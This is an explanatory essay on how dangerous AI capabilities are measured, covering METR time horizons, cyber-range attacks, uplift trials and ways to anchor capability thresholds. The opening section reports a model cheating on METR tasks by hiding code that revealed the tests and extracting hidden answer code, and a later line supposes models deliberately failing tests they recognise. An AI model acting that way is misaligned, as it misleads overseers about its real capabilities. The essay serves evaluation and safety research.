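The method failed most clearly in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

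METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The figure of 11.3 hours is probably too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The figure of 270 hours is almost certainly too high, because reading the answer doesn't show that a model could have worked it out. Finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill, and a worrying one in cybersecurity, but the human times measure how long the intended task takes, not how hard it is to cheat. The only real solution is to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

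METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of the best existing ones. METR fell back on this comparison with other models because the absolute measure had failed. The argument is sensible as long as we have good evidence that those other models are below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further and put the model below "High", the lower of the company's thresholds for self-improvement.

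### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose title says that models' research abilities are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

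At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

The models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can easily train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, so the horizon may be rising fastest on the kind of task METR can most easily include.

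Timing people on tasks this long takes a lot of labor. Even the original set required 2,529 hours of human attempts. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates each task's difficulty from the results of many AI models. It uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours, and can then predict the human time for new tasks without timing anyone.

The saving has a drawback for danger thresholds, because the predicted task lengths now depend on which models supplied the results. If companies trained their models heavily on one kind of task, those tasks would look easier and their predicted human times would fall, even though people still took just as long. A threshold set in hours would then partly measure models against one another.

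### What a horizon doesn't mean

According to Kwa's note, a 4-hour horizon describes the human work that a model replaces, and models usually finish that work much faster than people do. People often misread the figure as how long the model can work on its own. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

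A short time horizon does not rule out a model being useful in some longer attacks. If an attacker can divide a month of work into independent one-hour pieces, such as checking a thousand programs for the same weakness, a model with a horizon of a few hours could do much of it.

Kwa also warns against assuming that people can hand over any task shorter than a model's horizon. Some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure horizons at 99% reliability because that would take about 300 very varied tasks of each length, with almost none broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a model automates, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

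Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's time-horizon chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. METR agrees that the chart doesn't show this. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score, and METR's tasks leave these out.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, but tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. This fits the argument in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that equal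 steps on a scale needn't be equal steps in ability.

Nobody knows whether a similar flat stretch exists beyond 30 hours. If it does, horizons could rise from 40 to 400 hours with little real improvement. If there is a steep stretch instead, horizons would barely move while models became much more capable.

Kwa's main reply is that the trend is much more reliable than any single measurement. If METR's tasks are too easy, every model's measured horizon is too long by a similar factor, so the errors largely cancel when we compare models. He writes that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he stands by the long-run rate of growth.

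The chart is still useful for forecasting if its measured horizons are off by a factor of two, because if horizons double every 3.6 months, that error changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by only 3.6 months. But a developer deciding whether to release a model today needs to know that model's current horizon, which is what METR is least sure of.

### Has anyone linked a horizon to a danger?

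So far, nobody has shown that models become dangerous at any particular time horizon. Kwa and colleagues thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and they couldn't rule out that a model with a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would be capable of catastrophic harm. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, and they did no experiment to test whether models become dangerous at that horizon.

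We can now partly check the first suggestion, since horizons have reached about 40 hours. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a separate METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it used to be, with most of the increase due to AI. This is roughly what Kwa and colleagues expected, which suggests the horizon could be useful as an early warning. However, this is one estimate for one company, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and it doesn't show that anything special happens at 20 or 40 hours. The developer would do better to measure the speed-up directly if it wants to know whether AI is speeding up research.

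The second suggestion may soon matter as well. A one-month horizon (167 working hours) is about two doublings above 40 hours, so at the current rate models would reach it in mid-2027. The original paper's central estimate was mid-2029, but its estimate based on the faster trend since 2024 was 2027 or even late 2026.

Turning a horizon into a danger threshold would require starting from a specific harm. Suppose a damaging cyberattack takes a skilled person 20 hours. The invented model with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have about a 20% chance of completing it, if the attack resembled METR's tasks. An attacker who tried it on 50 similar companies could expect about ten successes. The model would be dangerous even though the attack is five times longer than its horizon, because the horizon uses a 50% success rate for convenience, not because that rate reflects how much harm people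 are willing to accept.

The calculation also assumes that the attack is about as hard for a model as other 20-hour tasks. We can't check this from METR's average for software tasks. We would need to time people on realistic attacks and measure how often models complete them, and we could then base the threshold on the attacks themselves.

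## Tests of dangerous tasks and comparisons with people

Testers who know only a model's time horizon on ordinary software tasks still have to estimate what it could do in an attack. They can avoid much of that guesswork by measuring something closer to the harm. They can have the model attack a simulated network, compare its work with that of a fixed group of specialists, or measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with its help.

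### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. The model starts with initial access to the network and works without human help. It completes the range only if it gets through the whole sequence.

Many earlier tests used separate hacking puzzles, such as finding the flaw in a single program. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% of one public set on the first attempt. But *AgentCyberRange* (2026) points out that such puzzles don't require a model to find a way into a network, establish a foothold, explore the internal network and take over several machines. Its eight ranges, with 156 internal machines, are public, so outsiders can repeat the tests. But a company could also train its models on public ranges, which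 is a reason for governments to keep some ranges private.

Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps, but never finished.

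Most of the damage in an attack usually comes at the end, so a model that completes half the steps isn't half as dangerous as one that completes them all. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Completed attacks would stay rare for a long time and then rise quickly. The average number of steps completed therefore gives an earlier warning, but a completed attack is better evidence of danger.

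Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often, which could be a real improvement or chance. A model that succeeds one time in five will also, by chance, fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time.

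### Zero Energy

The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route, so the models had to find their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run.

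Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on a cyber range. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that the model's true success rate on this range is above about 78%.

The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. This was the right choice for a capability threshold, because a developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding which safeguards it needs. But it means an ordinary user of the public version couldn't expect the same results. A setup error also made part of the attack easier than the institute had intended, which weakens the result somewhat.

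The most important condition is that no security team was watching the network. Suppose an attack takes 20 actions that a team could notice. If the team has a 2% chance of catching and stopping each one, the attack succeeds 67% of the time, but at 10% it succeeds only 12% of the time. A range without defenders can't show which chance of detection is more realistic. It also may not show how stealthy a model can be, since there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

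An attacker who starts outside the network also has to get in. Anterola and colleagues note that tests on The Last Ones use a fixed way in, so that results are comparable. For real attacks, they combine the chances of getting in through a deceptive email and through vulnerable software:

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − *p*_email) × (1 − *p*_software).

If the chances are 10% and 5%, the attacker gets in 14.5% of the time. Combined with the 12% chance of escaping the security team, the overall chance is about 1.8%. That would reassure a single company, but an attacker who tried 1,000 similar companies could expect about 18 successes. All these figures are invented except the 32 steps and the test results, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones.

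OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing that ability directly. Whether the models passed depends on whether a hardened network that nobody is monitoring counts as a hardened target. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, was at the Critical level.

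### Have attacks increased?

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been fixing weaknesses at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This suggests that the completion of cyber ranges by April 2026 did not mean immediate harm.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and that their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker previously lacked. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

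Expected harm is the number of attempts × the chance of success × the harm per success. The agency's account is mostly about the number of attempts, while a cyber range measures the chance of success. A developer that checked only whether its best model could complete the hardest range would have missed the increase the agency described, because much of it seems to have come from cheap models working on easy targets.

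### A fixed group of people

Biological tests often compare models with human specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a task developed with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Participants receive a small set of biological sequences with measurements of how well each performs some function. They predict the measurements for other sequences and then design new sequences that perform better. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US labour market for machine learning in biology.

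The 57 participants had two to three hours. Each model had two hours of computing with standard software and made eight attempts. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of participants' scores and the best participant's score, and compared each model's average score with them. Mythos Preview passed the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, but did not match the best participant on either.

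A model that outscores 43 people in a fixed group of 57 today will still outscore 43 of them in 2030, because their scores are already recorded. The 75th percentile of the group is therefore a fixed score, and the comparison with people shows what that score means. A percentile among current AI models changes as developers release and retire models.

This works only if the group stays closed. If Dyno kept adding participants who used AI, the human scores would probably rise, and a model's percentile would fall even if the model stayed the same.

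The choice of people also matters, especially for the higher mark. If scores follow a bell curve, testing a different 57 people would typically move the 75th percentile by about 0.2 standard deviations and the top score by nearly 0.5. The top score also probably includes some good luck, while the model's average over eight attempts doesn't, so a model exactly as skilled as the best participant would usually fall short of that score.

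Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that by September, one of the model's eight attempts at prediction had beaten the best participant. One such attempt isn't enough under Anthropic's rule, but someone misusing the model could also make eight attempts, and would benefit from the best one if they could identify it.

Anthropic had also found better ways to score the task. For example, prediction accuracy for the top 5% of sequences separated recent models more clearly than accuracy across all sequences. Anthropic reported the new scores but kept applying the two marks to the old ones, so that results would stay comparable with those of earlier models. Developers should handle fixed thresholds this way, even if the old scores are less informative.

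Less obvious changes can also cause drift. Anthropic updated the software for its test of practical virology knowledge so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. After the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. This reversed their order, although both remained far above the experts' average.

Beating people on a test doesn't necessarily show that a model is dangerous. Opus 4.5 scored 52% on a set of creative biology questions, compared with 14% for a group of biologists with PhDs. Anthropic said it was unclear what score should count as passing, since nobody knew how the questions related to weapons development. It used the test only to see whether a model was much better than earlier ones. It warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which models improve in small steps and cross an important threshold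 without anyone noticing.

### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, testers give one group access to the model, give a control group only ordinary tools, and set both the same task. The result is usually a ratio:

uplift = average score with the model / average score of the control group.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute found no such trials at the six other AI companies it examined.

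Later trials asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Before the trial of Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it would treat either an uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 as an important warning. A critical failure is a mistake that would probably ruin the whole protocol.

| Model | Average score with the model | Uplift | Control group's average, from the ratio | Critical failures with the model |
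|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32× | 0.31 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82× | 0.27 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97× | 0.34 | 5.8 |

People with Opus 4.5 scored 34% higher than people with Opus 4, but the uplift rose by only 8% because the control group also did better. Everyone in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two. If Anthropic had divided the new score by the old control group's average, the uplift would have been about 2.4, well above the mark. That comparison would have been unfair, since the people with Opus 4.5 also benefited from the extra time, but it shows how much the ratio depends on the control group.

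Uplift also falls when the control group gets better tools. Suppose people with Opus 4.5 still score 0.668, but the control group can now use Opus 4 and scores 0.498. The uplift falls from 1.97 to 1.34, although Opus 4.5 is just as capable as before and people using it write equally good protocols.

The ratio also has a ceiling. If the highest possible score is 1 and the control group averages 0.5, even a model that enabled perfect protocols would reach an uplift of only 2. If the control group averages more than 0.5, no model can reach 2. The number of critical failures doesn't have this problem, because it is counted only in the protocols people produce with the model.

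Anthropic now measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which gives the ratio a frozen reference point, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

Anthropic did not report a confidence interval for the uplift of 1.97, but it would probably have been wide, because the trial had only 10 people with the model and 11 in the control group. If scores in each group had a standard deviation of 0.15, which is a guess, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. The trial could then show that Opus 4.5 helped people a lot, but not whether the uplift was above or below the threshold.

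### A mark that moved

Anthropic tightened the threshold for its next trials. In its system card for Mythos Preview, a result counts as notable if people using the model average fewer than 1.8 critical failures, down from 4.5. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

Anthropic had reasons for the change. It had called the old threshold highly conservative and said it might revise it, since even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. It had also started using the trial as evidence about known weapons, and it was already applying safeguards for those to Mythos Preview. Still, a threshold that a company changes between models is much weaker than one it has to keep, even when each change is reasonable.

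The results were also noisy. People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people with the older Opus 4.5. Each group had only ten people, and they spread the same 16 hours of work over three days with Opus 4.6 and four with Opus 4.5, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful for this task.

Anthropic's most serious biological threshold concerns whether a model can replace a rare specialist, not whether it doubles someone's score. In September, Anthropic reported an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Those teams did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the teams with one.

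Every team had the model, so we can't tell how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model can replace much of a specialist's knowledge. Seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which is relevant but much weaker evidence than a control group would provide. With only five teams, the graders could also easily have missed a real difference between specialists and generalists.

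### Ruling danger out

How well these tests can rule out a dangerous capability depends on whether the dangerous activity requires the tested ability and whether the model did as well as it could.

| Test | What a poor result suggests | What a strong result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | The model probably can't carry out a similar attack on a better-defended network | It can complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network |
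| Zero Energy | Little, since the model may still succeed against easier targets | It can break into a hardened network that nobody is watching |
| Sequence design | It lacks a skill that Anthropic considers necessary for designing new biological weapons | It has one necessary skill among many |
| Virus protocol trial | It gives little help with planning, if the trial is large enough | It helps people write better protocols, which they may be unable to carry out |

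Testers can't be sure that a model did as well as it could. For many biological tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards removed, but it sometimes still refused or did worse than it should have. Anthropic also says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for highly experienced researchers. In its exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model's suggestions caught more of its mistakes. A trial with users who lack this skill could understate what more skilled users would achieve.

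A model that recognises a test could also fail on purpose, though it can't complete an attack that is beyond its ability. It might attack a cyber range because it knows the network is simulated, but refuse to attack a real network.

Rule-out tests also saturate. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as evidence that a model was below the relevant threshold, scores above 80% as evidence that it was above, and scores in between as a reason for more tests. Opus 4.5 scored 85% on one task and 91% on the other.

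Cyber ranges saturate quickly too. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the AI Security Institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". Some harder tests remain, including those from the security company Irregular, in which models look for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 63% of the easy challenges and none at the highest level, called Elite. But it solved more of the hard challenges (39%) than the medium ones (30%), so the labels don't reliably predict what a model will find difficult. Its failure on the Elite challenges therefore doesn't show that it would fail at every attack a person would consider equally hard.

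High scores can also be misleading. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA that gets past safety screening, because the automatic scoring can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would. The gap between scores and real-world ability is larger in the virology trials, because even a perfect written protocol would leave difficult laboratory work to do. Anthropic is funding longer studies of how much practical skill matters.

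As models have saturated the automated tests, Anthropic has relied more on specialists who try to plan an attack with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means the model is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights that only a few experts in the world could provide. No expert has yet given a model a 4, which is part of why Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare specialists. The ratings compare a model with people and don't depend on how other models perform, but they vary widely between experts. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3 and one gave it a 0.

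## Tying a relative score to a fixed threshold

Tests of dangerous tasks need specialists, money and time. Measuring even a time horizon on software tasks takes at least a week or two per model, according to METR, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Relative scores usually take fewer resources, so it would help developers if they could mark a fixed point on a relative scale and know what a model scoring above it can do.

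Nguyen and Fithian point to a precedent in education, the Lexile Framework, which ties an abstract score for reading ability to something outside the test. Time horizons do the same with hours of human work. Epoch didn't tie the ECI to anything external, which makes it easier to combine many benchmarks.

### Frozen reference models

The simplest way to anchor a relative scale is to keep some old models in every comparison. Suppose tests have shown that model R can't complete a certain attack and that model S can. A regulator could then set the threshold at S's score. If a new calculation raises every score by 50 points, the threshold rises by 50 points too.

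This assumes that S stays available and unchanged, which is easiest if anyone can download it. S will eventually be too weak for precise comparisons with the newest models, but the threshold needs precision only for models close to S. The bigger problem is that two models can have the same overall score but different strengths. S may have completed the attack because it is unusually good at computer security, while a newer model with the same score may be better at law.

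People can also anchor the scale to the wrong model. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes its private benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic at first assigned 130 points to the second model it released as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Epoch assigns 130 to the first. Anthropic corrected this in its next system card. The second Sonnet scores about 134 on Epoch's scale, so the same mistake there, with GPT-5 still fixed at 150, would raise a model's score from 165 to about 168.5. Epoch AI also says it may revisit its anchors, so any threshold in ECI points should name the reference models and the version of the index.

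### Shared questions

Exam boards write new questions every year but need the pass mark to represent the same ability. One solution, which testers call equating, is to put some secret questions in both years' exams and use them to adjust the pass mark. Suppose last year's and this year's students both get 60% of the shared questions right, so the two groups seem equally able. On the rest of the exam, last year's students averaged 65% and this year's average 55%. The new questions are harder, so a pass mark of 50% on last year's questions becomes about 40% on this year's.

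Shared benchmarks can link two versions of a capability index in the same way. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 100 and 120 on the old scale and 0 and 2 on the new one. The conversion is then

old value = 100 + 10 × new value,

and an old threshold of 115 becomes 1.5.

Equating assumes that the shared questions are as hard for the new test-takers as they were for the old ones. If companies have trained their models on those questions, the models will look more able than they are. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could instead train its model to fail them.

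Keeping some questions secret makes leaks easier to detect. METR (2026) has published about 15% of its time-horizon tasks. When it excluded those tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, which suggests that leaks weren't distorting the results much. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception.

Shared questions also become too easy. Ho and colleagues expect that both o1 and o3 would answer nearly all of WinoGrande correctly, so the benchmark that fixes their scale can't distinguish between the best models. Those models' scores depend on a series of harder benchmarks linked back to WinoGrande, and each step adds some error.

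### People in the contest

Organisers can use people instead of a model as the fixed competitor. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons.

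If we fix the human work's rating at 1,000, a model whose work graders prefer 64% of the time has a rating of 1,100. Adding new models doesn't change that rating, because graders compare each model only with the same human work. The graders still add noise, since two of them agreed only 71% of the time. They could also sometimes guess which model's work they were reading, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

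Patwardhan and colleagues say their measure has no upper limit because they could replace the human work with work from increasingly strong models. But that would turn the test back into a comparison between models, unless they first compared each replacement with the human work.

"As good as a professional" also means different things on different tests. The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with paid freelancers on projects such as architecture, animation and web apps. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the freelancers on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. Although Fable 5 is much newer than Opus 4.1, its score is far lower because the projects and the standard are different.

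To use this method for a danger threshold, organisers would need specialists in the dangerous work. Even then, a preference doesn't show whether the work is good enough to cause harm. Graders might prefer a human's attack plan to a model's nine times out of ten, even if both would work.

### Described levels of difficulty

The last method needs no fixed competitor. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three example questions for each level. A question about what someone falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

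The researchers had GPT-4o assign demand levels to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. To measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences, they took the questions where that knowledge was the highest demand, plotted the model's success rate at each level, and found the level at which it would succeed half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3.

This result doesn't depend on other models or on how many hard questions the test includes. Llama answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If testers included each level-5 question 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

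A time horizon is a simpler scale of this kind, with human working time as the only demand. Using 18 demands helps explain why a model fails. If an attack requires level 4 in logical reasoning and the model is at level 2, the model will probably fail even if it has all the relevant chemistry knowledge. A regulator could describe the demands of a dangerous task and restrict models that meet all of them.

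The method depends on consistent labels. GPT-4o's levels correlated well with those that five people agreed on (0.86 on average), but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to check either against. The scale could drift if a newer model assigned the levels. It also puts everything from level 5 upwards in one category, so it can't separate levels in the range where a danger threshold would probably be. The questions came from ordinary text benchmarks, so somebody would still have to check that the levels predict success at real attacks.

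### Converting ECI points into hours

We can also tie one scale to another. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5 has 150 points by definition, and METR originally measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. If a doubling takes *k* points, then

horizon = 2 h 17 min × 2^((ECI − 150) / *k*).

Suppose a regulator wants to restrict models with horizons of 40 hours or more. Forty hours is about 4.1 doublings above GPT-5's horizon. At 5 points per doubling, that is 20.7 points, so the threshold would be near 171.

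| Points per doubling | ECI at a 40-hour horizon | Predicted horizon at an ECI of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 167 | 36.5 hours |
| 5 | 171 | 21 hours |
| 6 | 175 | 14.5 hours |

The 5-point rule fits older models well. By Ho and colleagues' figures, GPT-4 would have about 125 points, and Nguyen and Fithian give it a horizon of 4 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 5.1 times over the 25 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or once every 4.9 points. Ho and colleagues' formula, fitted to many models, implies one doubling about every 4.5 points.

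The rule does worse on newer models. Epoch used the ECI to predict horizons of 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Aigazine. METR measured about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. The measured horizons were about 1.7 and 1.9 times as long as predicted.

GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 in Lee's figures, so the 5-point rule predicts a time horizon of 21 hours. But according to Faisal, METR found in its November update that the model can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a horizon of about 40 hours, a doubling has taken only 3.9 points since GPT-5. A law meant to restrict models with 40-hour horizons by setting a threshold of 171 points would not have covered GPT-6 Astra, although its horizon was already near 40 hours.

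Part of the gap may come from METR's new tasks. If GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours on them, each doubling of the horizon would correspond to 4.3 ECI points. The general trends give a similar figure. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months, so each doubling corresponds to 4.2 points. Four points therefore seems a better guess than five, but the change in the estimate shows why any converted threshold written into law should be kept up to date.

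A close fit to past models doesn't solve this problem. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found a relation between Anthropic's index and METR's horizons with an R² above 0.99, and used it to predict horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's tasks at the time were too short to check the second figure, so the post suggests checking its predicted 80% horizons of 2.6 and 5.5 hours instead. A threshold based on the 80% horizon would stay measurable for longer, but that horizon depends more on the choice of curve.

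The hours are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 5 points per doubling, that would move the converted threshold by 6 points. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

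Finally, the conversion gives hours on METR's tasks, not hours of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons converted from the ECI with data on research tasks inside two companies. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, since no model can reach 80% at any length if a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, so a large gap is not surprising.

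### Choosing the cut score

Even a perfect conversion would not give the regulator a reason to set the threshold at 40 hours. Educational testers call the pass mark a cut score, and they call the process of choosing it standard setting. In the widely used Angoff method, experts imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate that person's chance of answering each question correctly. If the chances on five questions are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the cut score is their sum, 2.5 out of 5.

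Security experts could do the same by imagining a model that is only just dangerous. This would be harder for them than for teachers, who have met many borderline students. The gap between the two pass marks in Glass's example suggests that the experts' answers would vary a lot.

The threshold can also be set from the amount of harm society will accept. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, each success costs $5 million, and the attack takes a skilled person 20 hours. If society will accept $100 million of damage a year, the success rate must stay below 2%. For a model whose success falls with task length as in the earlier example (a slope of 0.6 per doubling), the horizon must then stay below about 13 minutes. If society will accept $1 billion a year, the success rate can reach 20% and the horizon can reach 4 hours.

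The 13-minute figure depends on the far end of the curve, where the curve is least reliable. But the larger difference between the two thresholds comes from how much damage people will accept, which is a political choice.

### Deciding when the estimate is uncertain

Suppose a company has promised not to release any model with a horizon of 16 hours or more. Its testers estimate 10 hours, and the upper end of their 95% interval is 23 hours. The company can release the model if it acts on the estimate, but not if it acts on the upper bound.

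Acting on the estimate is simple, but it ignores how good the evidence is. If the error is symmetric in doublings, there is about a 14% chance that the true horizon is above 16 hours. A model with a true horizon of exactly 16 hours would pass about half the time.

Acting on the upper bound catches more of the dangerous models but also holds back more of the safe ones. Here the upper bound is 2.3 times the estimate, so the rule effectively lowers the threshold to an estimate of 7 hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the company would start withholding models about four months earlier. Withholding a model with a 14% chance of being dangerous is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model would do more than about six times as much damage as withholding a safe one. The ratio is surely much higher than six for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it may not be for one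 that makes ordinary fraud slightly easier.

The upper bound can be very high when testers run short of hard tasks. The upper bound Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the estimate. With intervals this wide, the company would have to withhold any model with an estimate above about 3 hours. That seems excessive, but it gives the company a good reason to pay for better tests, a reason it would lack if it acted on the estimate.

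An upper bound can also be too low, because METR's intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%, but the wider intervals still don't account for a systematic error across all the tasks.

The company could also set an earlier warning level, for example at 8 hours. The model with an estimate of 10 hours would exceed that level, so the company would test it on realistic attacks before deciding whether to release it. A false alarm would lead to some extra testing instead of a cancelled release.

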